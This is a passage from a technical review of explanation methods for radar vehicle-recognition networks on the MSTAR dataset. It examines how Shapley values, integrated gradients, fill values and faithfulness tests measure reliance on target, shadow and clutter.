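The accuracies reported by Belloni and colleagues give an interaction of 36 points for target and clutter, 16 for shadow and clutter, and 11 for target and shadow. Target and clutter therefore contribute to this network's accuracy mostly in combination. However, the 36 averages 18 points when the shadow is blacked out and 54 when it is visible. This gap may be a real three-way effect, or the network may do badly on any chip with a black patch, which would make whichever region completes the image look important.

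The surrounding context also affects how strongly neighbouring parts of an image interact. In *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN's Cognition*, Feng, Ji and colleagues divided images into 81 patches and measured the interaction between neighbouring patches while varying how many others were visible. In four networks, interactions on MSTAR chips were strongest when an intermediate number of patches were visible. On photographs, they were strongest when very few or nearly all were visible.

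### Eight networks on MSTAR

In 2023, Li and colleagues set out to measure how much networks overfit to clutter, which earlier studies had mostly judged from maps or from separate accuracies. They used the SARbake masks and defined v as the network's score for the true class before softmax, the step that converts scores into probabilities. They filled hidden regions with noise because black would resemble shadow. The noise consisted of the absolute values of random numbers drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 0.1). They focused mainly on how the regions contribute to correct recognition during training, since the finished networks make few mistakes.

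Scores before softmax have no common scale, so Li and colleagues converted the values into shares:

share of region i = φᵢ / (|φ(T)| + |φ(S)| + |φ(C)|)

The table gives the averages of five repetitions. Its last column of shares comes from a later experiment in which the contrast between vehicle and ground was evened out.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Target | Shadow | Clutter | Test accuracy | Clutter, contrast evened out |
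|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.30 | 44.52% | 19.57% | 35.91% | 95.70% | 6.56% |
| AM-CNN | 2.60 | 53.23% | 19.69% | 27.08% | 97.17% | 11.23% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.02 | 40.79% | 28.18% | 31.03% | 92.83% | 24.17% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.53 | 38.16% | 28.55% | 33.29% | 93.06% | 23.91% |
| MVGGNet | 16.81 | 33.02% | 32.77% | 34.21% | 95.83% | 22.52% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.29 | 34.53% | 26.08% | 39.39% | 95.81% | 36.85% |
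| ResNet-50 | 23.53 | 36.46% | 25.74% | 37.80% | 98.00% | 36.31% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.83 | 27.35% | 22.96% | 49.69% | 98.19% | 45.32% |

Clutter's share of the score ranged from 27.08% in AM-CNN to 49.69% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, which also had the highest test accuracy of the eight networks. The shadow had the smallest share in every network, consistent with the ranking from Belloni and colleagues' data, although MVGGNet's score was split almost equally among the three regions.

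A region can have a large share of the score without having a large absolute effect. Clutter added slightly less to ConvNeXt-Tiny's score (5.38) than to A-ConvNet's (5.80). Its share is larger for ConvNeXt-Tiny mainly because the target added only 2.96 to that network's score, compared with 7.19 for A-ConvNet.

The strongest interaction was between clutter and target in all of the eight networks except MVGGNet. In the A-ConvNet training run that Li and colleagues describe, the interactions grew over time. Clutter's share rose early, which they interpret as the network first learning differences in the background. The other networks' curves differed, but clutter always accounted for part of the score.

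### The contrast between vehicle and ground

Li and colleagues trace part of this reliance to the signal-to-clutter ratio, the mean brightness of the target divided by that of the clutter, in decibels:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean target / mean clutter)

In the training set, this ratio ranges from 9.3 decibels for the BTR70 to 16.7 for the ZSU-23/4, so the target is on average about 2.9 times as bright as the ground for the BTR70 and 6.9 times for the ZSU-23/4. Each class's ratio in the test set is within 0.7 decibels of its training value. A network could therefore narrow down the class from this contrast alone.

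The target's Shapley value in A-ConvNet was negative for the four classes with the lowest ratios (BTR70, BMP2, BRDM2 and BTR60). This means that replacing the vehicle with noise would have raised the score for the correct class, on average over the combinations. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned the wrong features for these vehicles.

Low contrast may not be the only reason, because these four classes are also MSTAR's four armoured carriers, which are easy to confuse with one another. The result also does not fully hold for other networks. The target value calculated from Belloni and colleagues' accuracies is near zero for the BRDM2 but between 31 and 51 points for the other three carriers.

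To test whether the contrast causes the reliance on clutter, Li and colleagues removed the differences between classes. For each chip they drew a new ratio SCR′ at random between 11 and 14 decibels and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

The target and shadow stayed as they were. If the new ratio is 12.5 decibels, the grass around a typical BTR70 becomes about 31% darker and the grass around a typical ZSU-23/4 about 63% brighter.

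A-ConvNet's clutter share fell from 35.91% to 6.56%, so its reliance on clutter depended largely on the contrast. The clutter shares of the two ResNets and ConvNeXt-Tiny changed by less than five percentage points. Multiplying all the grass by the same number leaves its texture intact, and Li and colleagues conclude that large networks memorise this texture.

The networks differ in pretraining as well as size. MVGGNet and the three larger networks started from weights trained on photographs, while the four smaller ones did not. Pretraining is unlikely to have caused the high clutter shares, because Li and colleagues found that it made ConvNeXt-Tiny overfit less to clutter. They acknowledge that the design of the networks could still matter. The unchanged clutter also contains more than grass texture, including any multipath echoes outside the vehicle masks.

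More recent evidence supports the role of texture. In 2026, Shaya put the chips on a logarithmic scale and then stretched the contrast using only the visible pixels. This removes most of the information about the ground's overall brightness, and with the vehicle hidden there is no target to compare the ground with. Networks trained only on the outermost ground still recognised most of the MSTAR vehicles, so that ground must contain class information beyond the signal-to-clutter ratio.

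The ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the ground, because the MSTAR conversion tool scales each image to a fixed brightness range. A vehicle with one very bright corner can make the surrounding grass darker, so some of the information that Li and colleagues removed may have been about the vehicle. Test accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points across all eight networks. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger difference between training and test clutter after re-weighting.

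### What a share of the score means

Other measurements of the same networks produced quite different shares. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the normalised confidence instead of the raw score and averaged over the test set. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the raw score, but with black fill, training chips of only three classes, and two regions separated by a brightness threshold. Such a threshold keeps the bright returns and removes the shadow along with the ground, so the shadow probably counted as clutter.

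| Measurement | Clutter share, A-ConvNet | Clutter share, MVGGNet |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, three regions, ten classes | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| Peng and colleagues, three regions, ten classes | 24.0% | 32.8% |
| Li and colleagues, two regions, three classes | 27.7% | 55.7% |

Even the order of the two networks changes. In the last row, the networks also received different crops, with 88-pixel chips for A-ConvNet and 128-pixel chips, which include more ground, for MVGGNet. Li and colleagues call the Shapley value a rough estimate of the effect of clutter, and the table suggests that values can be safely compared only within one set-up.

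The choice of output affects what a share means as well as how large it is. Grass that raises all ten class scores equally gets a positive Shapley value if v is the score before softmax, but zero if v is the confidence after softmax. Accuracy is cruder still, because it can change only when the predicted class changes.

The shares depend on how negative values are handled. In the worked example, the D7's target, shadow and clutter had values of 66.3, 54.8 and −21.2. Dividing by their sum gives shares of 66%, 55% and −21%, while the formula of Li and colleagues gives 47%, 39% and −15%. Jang and colleagues compared regions using absolute SHAP values, which would turn the clutter's share into +15%. Readers then couldn't tell whether the clutter supported the correct class or counted against it. Averaging signed values over many chips can instead understate a region's influence, because positive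 and negative effects cancel.

Peng and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when they replaced the clutter in the test chips with real clutter from MSTAR's large scenes without targets. This has to be measured separately because a network with a clutter share of 30% will not necessarily get 30% of its answers wrong on different ground.

| Network | Clutter share | Accuracy lost on other ground (percentage points) |
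|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 24.0% | 47.6 |
| AM-CNN | 27.8% | 48.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 56.7 |
| MVGGNet | 32.8% | 69.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 34.8% | 72.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.0% | 64.8 |

Networks with larger clutter shares tended to lose more accuracy, so the share is informative, but every loss was about 1.5 to 2.1 times the share. One likely reason is that new ground can support a wrong class, whereas noise or black fill may only remove support for the right one. MobileNetV2 does not fit the pattern. Its shares for target, shadow and clutter add up to 108.7%, which should be impossible because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so at least one of the three is probably a misprint.

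A small clutter share does not guarantee robustness to changes in clutter either. After Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to ignore clutter, its clutter share was only 4.7%, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points on other ground. When they instead made the original clutter 3 decibels stronger, its accuracy fell by 17.5 points.

Nearly equal shares can also come from opposite situations. Another new calculation, which treats Shaya's inner square and outer ground as two players and scores an empty chip at 10%, gives the outer ground 32.8 of 89.1 points, or 37%. The clutter's share in the data of Belloni and colleagues is almost the same, at 38%, but their trained network needed the clutter, whereas Shaya's retrained networks did almost as well without the outer ground. Nearly all of the outer ground's value comes from what a network can learn when trained on it alone, so with retraining the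 Shapley value measures the information available in a region.

A network can also make legitimate use of the ground. *cc-Shapley* (2026) considers a measurement G that depends on both the quantity of interest Y and an unrelated disturbance C. C alone reveals nothing about Y, but it helps to interpret G, so it can receive a Shapley value that looks like a direct link to Y. In a radar chip, grass might act as C by providing a reference for judging how strongly the vehicle reflects. It would then receive part of the score even if the vehicles of every class stood on the same meadow. On MSTAR, the results with the vehicle hidden show that the ground also reveals the class directly, and a Shapley share does not separate the two uses.

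### When the regions are not independent

Calculating v requires images that no radar would record, such as a tank's shadow surrounded by noise. A network's response to these images may have little to do with its response to real chips. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) classifies choices of v by whether they use only images on the data manifold, the set of realistic images.

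Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, developed a version for MSTAR that stays on the manifold. They object that ordinary Shapley values treat pixels as independent, although the pixels of a radar image vary together. Their method has four steps:

1. Train StyleGAN2, an image generator, to produce chips from a short list of numbers U, and train a second network to find the list that reproduces a given chip.
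2. Calculate Shapley values for the numbers in the list instead of the pixels. When some numbers are fixed and the others unknown, v is the expected output of the recognition network over the images that the generator could produce.
3. Distribute the value of each number over the pixels in proportion to ∂I/∂Uₚ, the change in pixel brightness I when that number changes.
4. Mix the result with an ordinary Shapley map: M = α × M(manifold) + (1 − α) × M(ordinary). Choose α so that the network loses as little confidence as possible when it sees the chip multiplied by the map.

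Hu and colleagues call the mixture Fusion-SHAP. They tested how well each map predicts the change in the network's output when the image is disturbed. The error was 0.000071 for Fusion-SHAP, 0.0009 for ordinary Shapley values and 0.0000035 for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM failed one of their three theoretical criteria. Fusion-SHAP maps also changed less than those of the other methods when the chip was slightly disturbed. People's ratings of how valid the explanations looked, on a scale from 1 to 10, improved only slightly, from 5.70 to 5.95. Hu and colleagues conclude from the maps that shadow and interference spots, as well as the target, affect the network's output.

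The third step weakens the link to the Shapley value. If a number in the list brightens half of the pixels and darkens the other half by the same amount, its contributions to the pixels cancel, whatever its Shapley value. The pixel values therefore do not generally add up to the network's score, although Hu and colleagues treat the sum as preserved. Adjusting the method also takes a lot of computation, because changing the length of the list means learning the mapping again.

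Any method that keeps to realistic images has a more basic problem. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if v is an average over matching examples in the data, a feature the model never uses can receive a large value. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) finds the same weakness in on-manifold methods, which can give two correlated features similar importance even if the model depends on only one.

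MSTAR has this kind of correlation. Suppose half of the chips show a tank on wet grass and the other half show a truck on dry grass. Suppose also that a network uses only the vehicle, and outputs 1 for a tank and 0 for a truck. The table shows how the two approaches treat a tank chip.

| Visible part | v with realistic images only | v with the hidden part drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
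| Vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the vehicle** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of the grass** | **0.25** | **0** |

Suppose wet grass appears in a dataset only with tanks, and the network's score depends only on the vehicle. If the attribution method fills in hidden regions so that every image is realistic, wet grass implies a tank, so the grass gets as much credit as the vehicle. If the method instead draws the hidden vehicle at random, it produces chips that are missing from the dataset, such as a truck on wet grass, but it correctly gives the grass zero credit.

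*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the manifold idea to integrated gradients, building the path inside a generative model to keep the intermediate images closer to real data. However, detecting a background shortcut requires unrealistic combinations of vehicle and background, because only these separate the vehicle from the ground it stood on.

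## What replaces hidden pixels, and why shadow is hard to measure

A network built for 128-by-128 chips needs 16,384 input numbers, so a researcher cannot leave a region out and must hide it by replacing its pixels with other numbers, called fill values. For photographs, the usual fill is black. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, justifies this choice on the grounds that a black image signifies the absence of objects.

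In a radar image, black means that no echo came back, as in a radar shadow. Blacking out a tank therefore leaves a tank-shaped shadow where the tank stood, rather than an empty field. Blacking out the clutter makes the whole field look like shadow, so the real shadow loses the brighter ground that marked its edge, while blacking out the shadow hardly changes the image.

### Why a pixel that matches its fill value scores zero

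Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of the score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between a pixel and its fill value. If the two are equal, the attribution is zero, however steep the slope. Occlusion tests have the same limitation, because covering a region with the values it already has leaves the chip and the output unchanged. The Shapley value of such a region is also zero, because revealing it never changes the score, whatever order the regions are revealed in.

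A user who picks one constant fill value therefore assumes that pixels of that brightness don't matter, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. Dark lesions in skin photographs are a close parallel to the radar shadow. Black is strongly associated with melanoma in these photographs, and *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black fill because the dark lesion that the doctor cares about would receive almost no importance.

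A small example shows how much is at stake. Suppose a network computes its score for one class as

score = 2 × target mean − 3 × shadow mean

so that it favours bright vehicles with dark shadows. On one chip the mean brightness is 0.80 for the target, 0.02 for the shadow and 0.20 for the clutter, which gives a score of 1.54. Because the score is a weighted sum, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all agree. Each region receives its weight multiplied by the difference between its real brightness and the fill value.

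| Fill | Brightness | Target | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.60 | −0.06 |
| Dim noise | 0.08 | 1.44 | +0.18 |
| Clutter level | 0.20 | 1.20 | +0.54 |
| Brighter noise | 0.25 | 1.10 | +0.69 |

The shadow seems to count slightly against the class when hidden pixels are filled with black, but it supplies almost a third of the total when they are filled at clutter level, even though the network and the chip are the same in every row. Black filling compares the real shadow with a perfectly dark one. A darker shadow would raise the score, so the real shadow's faint brightness lowers it slightly. Clutter-level filling compares the real shadow with no shadow at all, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether a network uses the shadow.

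The two rows for noise are for two readings of N(0, 0.1), the distribution Li and colleagues used to generate their noise fill. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the mean brightness is 0.08, and if it is the variance, the mean is 0.25. In the example, the choice of reading changes the shadow's value almost fourfold.

### Checking the advice to use Input×Gradient

In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024), Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories caution that many attribution methods use a black reference image and so give the shadow no influence. To study shadows, they recommend Saliency (the plain gradient map), Deconvolution (which passes a network's internal activations back to the image through reversed filters) and Input×Gradient.

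The plain gradient avoids the problem. In the example, it is 2 for the target and 3 for the shadow, whatever the fill value. But it measures only sensitivity. Like the plain gradient, deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's brightness.

Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, so it gives zero wherever the pixel is zero. In the example it gives the shadow 0.02 × (−3) = −0.06, the same value that black filling gave. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the method can be read as having a built-in zero reference. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a proof that integrated gradients with a zero reference equals Input×Gradient if the network is nonnegatively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every pixel by a positive factor multiplies the score by the same factor.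 Such a network's slope is constant along the path from black to the real chip, so the average slope equals the slope at the end. Common networks without bias terms have this property, but most real networks contain biases and have it only roughly, if at all.

Whether the advice works depends on how the software scales the chip before passing it to the network. Many programs subtract an average brightness and divide by a standard deviation. With an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the clutter becomes 0, the target 6 and the shadow −1.8. The slopes shrink to a tenth of their previous values, becoming 0.2 for the target and −0.3 for the shadow.

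| Input scale | Value of a shadow pixel | Input×Gradient, target | Input×Gradient, shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 1.60 | −0.06 |
| Average subtracted | −1.8 | 1.20 | +0.54 |

Zero now means average brightness, so Input×Gradient gives the same answer as clutter-level filling. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros would change in the same way, so it agrees with Input×Gradient about this shadow on either scale. The recommendation to prefer one of these two methods over the other helps only if the inputs are centred and the integrated-gradients reference is set to true black. Bauer and colleagues normalised their images but don't specify how, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

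On a logarithmic scale, a fill of zero no longer resembles shadow. When the scale spans 60 decibels, the example's shadow has a value of 0.43, the clutter 0.77 and the target 0.97, so a region filled with zero is far darker than any part of the chip. If a study reports "zero filling" without the input scale, readers therefore can't tell what replaced the hidden pixels.

### Comparing black, mean, noise and ground-like fills

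For radar images of vehicles, *Exploring the Explainability of SAR Target Classification Using Shap Method* (2024) compared zero, mean and random fill values for SHAP to help practitioners choose one. On an MSTAR chip, the mean is close to the clutter level because a tank covers only about 4% of the chip. In the example, the mean of all the pixels would be roughly 0.21, against 0.20 for the clutter. Filling with the mean therefore gives the shadow credit for being dark. It also makes the filled area perfectly smooth, unlike real grass in a radar image.

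Schlegel and Hänsch's study of floods is a real counterpart to the worked example. Calm water, much like a smooth road, looks dark to a radar because it reflects the beam away. They covered patches of satellite images with six different fills and recorded how the network's prediction of water elsewhere in the image changed.

| Fill | Covering water | Covering dry land |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the image data, or mean of dry land | Prediction gets worse | Slight improvement |
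| Minimum, or mean of water | Hardly any change | Prediction gets worse |
| Maximum | Prediction breaks down | Prediction gets worse |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | Slight improvement | Slightly worse |

A dark fill makes the land seem important and the dark water unimportant, and a brighter fill does the reverse. With 8-pixel patches filled with the mean value of water, the shorelines stood out because covering them enlarged the lakes. A fill of zero also need not be black. In their data, after normalisation, water averaged −1.6 and dry land 1.4 in one of the two polarisations, so zero would have looked like neither.

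Shuffling the pixels in a region keeps its brightness and destroys only its structure. This would be useless for a radar shadow, because the inside of a shadow is nearly uniform and shuffling it leaves a shadow of the same shape.

A researcher can average over many fills instead of choosing one. Expected gradients, the method in the 2019 study of attribution priors, takes its reference images from the dataset, so no single brightness automatically scores zero. On MSTAR, the vehicles stand at the centre of the chip and their shadows all point away from the radar, so the replacement for a shadow pixel would often be a pixel from another vehicle's shadow. The core that all shadows share would therefore get little attribution, and most of it would go to the edges, where vehicles differ. That seems sensible for studying how the network tells classes apart, but it doesn't measure what happens when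 the shadow is absent.

Another option is to learn the fill values. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) did this for small colour photographs, with one learned colour for each block of 4 by 4 pixels. Shapley values fell mainly on the background with a zero fill and mainly on the objects with the learned fill. The study presents this as an improvement, but it is worrying for anyone looking for a background shortcut, because changing only the fill moved the credit from the background to the object.

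None of these fills is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They propose a checklist that includes the reference. For radar chips, the reference entry would need to state the fill, the brightness scale, and whether the fill has speckle.

### Images unlike anything in training

Even a fill with the right brightness can mislead, because the network was not trained on chips with covered regions. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) describe a network that labelled a satellite image "agricultural land" with a certainty of 0.90. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the certainty rose to 0.99. With most of the image covered, it was still 0.38. An occlusion map of this image would show the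 farmland under the rectangle as evidence against "agricultural land".

Using noise instead of black doesn't remove the difficulty. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes both the black image and uniform random noise as outliers for a trained network, and explanations based on noise as no more meaningful than those based on black.

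The classic argument for zero filling is that a network without bias terms gives a black image a score of exactly zero, and the 2017 comparison of gradient methods found that the output is often near zero even with biases. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, neither an all-black chip nor a noise-filled one guaranteed a score of zero for every class, which is one reason they reported shares of the total instead of raw values. A fill that favours one class shifts the results for all of them, as the black chips probably did for the D7 bulldozer.

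Real clutter seems the most natural fill, and Belloni and colleagues suggest values that follow the clutter distribution. On MSTAR, however, grass from the same chip may carry the class information that the test is meant to examine, so replacing the vehicle with it could strengthen a background shortcut. Grass from another scene may point to a different class. For testing the shadow alone, grass from the same chip is better because it keeps the ground constant. The resulting image is still physically impossible, because the tank casts no shadow.

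Schlegel and Hänsch point out that when the prediction changes, it is unclear whether the missing information or the new information in its place caused the change. A control can help separate the two. If blacking out a shadow lowers accuracy because the network used the shadow, the same black shape on the grass at the other side of the vehicle should lower it much less. If it lowers accuracy equally, the fall has little to do with the shadow. There is some reason to suspect the black patch itself, because when Belloni and colleagues moved black squares across images, squares on open ground often led the network to misclassify BMP2s and BRDM2s. Either the network used that ground, or an extra dark patch was enough to confuse it.

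Retraining on the altered chips makes the removed regions part of the training distribution, but it also replaces the network under study with a new one. The result therefore measures how much useful information is available in the remaining pixels, rather than which pixels the original network used.

### The hole still has the vehicle's shape

A mask that follows a vehicle's outline removes its radar returns but preserves the outline. If the fill differs at all from the surrounding grass, a network can recover the hull's length and width from the edge of the mask. A network trained on such chips will learn to use this cue if it lowers the training error, and its accuracy "without the target" will then depend partly on information about the target.

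An outline alone can carry enough information to identify a vehicle. *Classification via the shadow region in SAR imagery* (2012) built a classifier for MSTAR that used only the profile of the shadow and no deep network. Using two views of each vehicle at right angles, it correctly identified more than 90% of the vehicles among five types. The second view helped because a single shadow gave too little information in some positions.

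The simplest remedy is to cut the same hole for every class. Shaya used squares of a fixed size and tested whether the masks still carried information about the class. MSTAR vehicles stand at the centre of the chip, so every mask is identical and carries none. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off centre and the square moves with them, so Shaya trained a network on the masks alone, with no radar data. It reached 5.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 2.5%. Networks given the real ground around the square reached 63.3%, so the position of the hole explains very little of that result.

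The same check would work for outline masks. The accuracy of a network trained only on black-and-white SARbake masks would measure how well their shapes alone predict the class. The check would be particularly useful for shadow, where almost all the information is in the edge. SARbake draws that edge from a 3D model of the vehicle, so a shadow cut out with its mask can have a cleaner silhouette than the radar recorded.

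### Weighing the evidence on shadow

The trained network of Belloni and colleagues recognised only 16% of chips from the shadow alone, while Heiligers and Huizing reported 77.0% in 2018. Heiligers and Huizing probably retrained their network. If so, both figures can be correct, because the higher one measures availability and the lower one sufficiency.

The low figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Belloni and colleagues blacked out everything except the shadow, so the chip showed a nearly black shape on a black field. Their other results show how little of the shadow remained visible. With the clutter black, the network recognised 34% of the vehicles from the target alone and 33% from target and shadow together, and no class's accuracy differed by more than eight percentage points between the two. A network that relied heavily on shadow edges could have produced the same numbers,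 because the black surround erased those edges.

The test for necessity is harder to interpret. Blacking out the shadow did the least damage, but accuracy still fell by 33 percentage points. Belloni and colleagues suggest the damage was smallest because a blacked-out shadow looks so much like a real one. The drop may still have been this large because the mask removed more than shadow. Late multipath echoes can fall in the shadow area, and a slightly misplaced mask could also cut off part of the vehicle's own returns. If so, part of the drop came from losing information about the target rather than the shadow.

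In the eight networks Li and colleagues studied, the shadow accounted for 20% to 33% of the score. This Shapley share averages over necessity, sufficiency and the cases in between, and because hidden regions were filled with noise, the shadow's darkness could contribute to it. In the data of Belloni and colleagues, where hidden regions were filled with black, the corresponding share was 15%. A lower share with black filling fits the worked example, although the networks and the measured outputs also differed. The 20% to 33% range should not be taken as the true figure, since a shadow replaced by noise is also unlike the images the networks were trained on.

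The case that shadow information is available to networks is the strongest. Two very different classifiers, one built on outlines in 2012 and the other a neural network, extracted a good deal of class information from shadows. The 2012 study also found that its shadow classifier's output was independent of the output of a classifier based on scattering centres, so the shadow seems to add information that the bright returns lack. Depending too precisely on the shadow's length could hurt a network on MSTAR's standard test, because the same vehicle's shadow is 14% longer at the test angle of 15 degrees than at the training angle of 17 degrees.

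How much a network trained on full chips uses the shadow is therefore still uncertain, and black filling is a poor way to measure it. A better test would swap shadows between vehicles seen from the same direction, for example by giving a T72 the shadow of a BTR70, and blend the edges into the surrounding grass. Every part of the chip would then resemble the training data, and no hole would reveal the outline. If the network then classified the T72 as a BTR70, it would be using the shadow.

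## Testing whether an explanation follows the network

Swapping the shadows of two vehicles would test one claim about one region, but an attribution map covers thousands of pixels. Except in experiments with a planted shortcut, nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Researchers therefore test a method indirectly, by checking whether its maps have a property that a correct map should have, such as changing when the network changes.

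### Scrambling the weights and the labels

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used photographs and small images of digits and clothing.

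| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Input×Gradient, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed the test. Guided backpropagation is a gradient map that drops negative values at each layer during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map.

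The last row matters most for radar. After several layers had been scrambled, the Input×Gradient and integrated gradients maps still showed a recognisable bird. The effect was especially strong for the digits, which are bright shapes on a black background, much like a vehicle on a chip. It occurs because both methods multiply by the pixel value. If the gradients are random numbers of the same average size everywhere, a corner of brightness 0.8 still gets, on average, four times the absolute value of grass at 0.2. The map then shows a vehicle even though the network contains no information about vehicles. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

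Passing the test proves only that a map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passes, but it can still highlight the wrong cell because it averages gradients.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained for different tasks. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. An MSTAR chip has one bright object in the middle, so even a sound method might produce similar maps before and after scrambling. A better test for radar would compare a network trained to classify the vehicle with one trained to classify the ground.

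### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation compares a map with the network's response to missing pixels:

1. Choose a random set S containing a fixed number of pixels.
2. Add up the map's values over S.
3. Replace the pixels in S with a fill value and record how far the class score falls.
4. Repeat with many sets and calculate the correlation between the sums and the falls.

In the notation of Bauer and colleagues, slightly simplified, this is

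μ = corr over S ( Σᵢ∈S gᵢ , f(x) − f(x_S) )

Here gᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, f is the class score, and x_S is the chip with the pixels in S replaced. A result of 1 means the sums and the falls lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Multiplying the whole map by ten does not change the result.

A high correlation shows that the map predicts how the network's score changes when this particular fill value replaces the pixels. The choice of fill value matters for the previous section's example network, whose score was twice the target brightness minus three times the shadow brightness. The table gives the correlation when the test hides the target, the shadow and the clutter one at a time.

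| Fill used to make the map | Test fills with black | Test fills at clutter level |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Clutter level | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Each map scores higher than the others when the test uses the same fill value as that map. A black-filled map that misses the shadow gets a perfect score when the test also fills with black, because the test misses the shadow too.

Random sets also provide little information about small objects. A tank covers about 4% of an MSTAR chip, so a set of 100 pixels contains about four from the tank, and the correlation depends on chance differences around that number. Hiding connected patches would produce larger differences to measure.

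### Removing pixels and retraining

A trained network may respond oddly to image chips with pixels removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this problem. The researcher ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a method's maps, replaces the top-ranked share with an uninformative value, and trains new networks on the altered images. At the paper's five training runs per method and share, comparing nine methods on six networks with five shares would take 1,350 runs.

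If removing pixels lowers accuracy, those pixels held information that the remaining pixels could not replace. If accuracy stays level, either the removed pixels were uninformative or others carry the same information. When several pixels are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

MSTAR has this redundancy, since Shaya's networks did almost as well without the outer ground. If a network relied entirely on the outer ground and a map showed this correctly, removing the highlighted pixels and retraining would barely lower accuracy, because the new network could use the vehicle. The correct map would therefore fail the test. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the important features of the dataset rather than those of a particular network, so in this report's terms it measures availability.

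Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores often improved when they altered finished maps without using the network or the data, even though such changes cannot add information about the network. They trace this to a bias towards blurry maps, which they also found in ROAD, a variant of the test. Removing pixels according to a blurry map probably takes out whole patches, whereas scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer what is missing. Grad-CAM maps would have this advantage on radar chips because they are enlarged smoothly from a few cells.

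### Stability under small changes

Average sensitivity is the average change in a map when small disturbances are added to the image, and max-sensitivity is the largest change. Su and colleagues used max-sensitivity when they judged occlusion the most reliable of eight methods on radar images of cities. Their network classified 83% to 84% of the images correctly, depending on the polarisation. Lower values in the table mean more stable maps.

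| Method | VH polarisation | VV polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| Deconvolution | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.136 | 0.153 |
| Plain gradient | 0.138 | 0.153 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.494 |

Guided backpropagation ranks second for stability, although its maps hardly changed in the earlier experiments when the network's weights were random. Grad-CAM ranks last, although its maps did change in those experiments. Stability can therefore be a sign that a map does not depend on the network's weights.

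In Su and colleagues' maps of an airport, occlusion, integrated gradients and Input×Gradient generally marked the airstrip. The team found deconvolution the hardest method to interpret, although it was fairly stable. Some of occlusion's stability presumably comes from the size of the square, which averages out fine detail. If a network's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar chips, a faithful map has to change too.

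### Localisation as a description of the network

Localisation scores compare a map with a mask of some region. One of them, relevance rank accuracy, is

RRA = |P ∩ H| / n

P is the set of pixels in the region, n is their number, and H is the set of the n pixels with the highest map values. A tank that covers 25 square metres fills about 625 pixels of an MSTAR chip. If 400 of the 625 highest values lie on the tank, the score is 400/625, or 0.64. A random map would score about 0.04.

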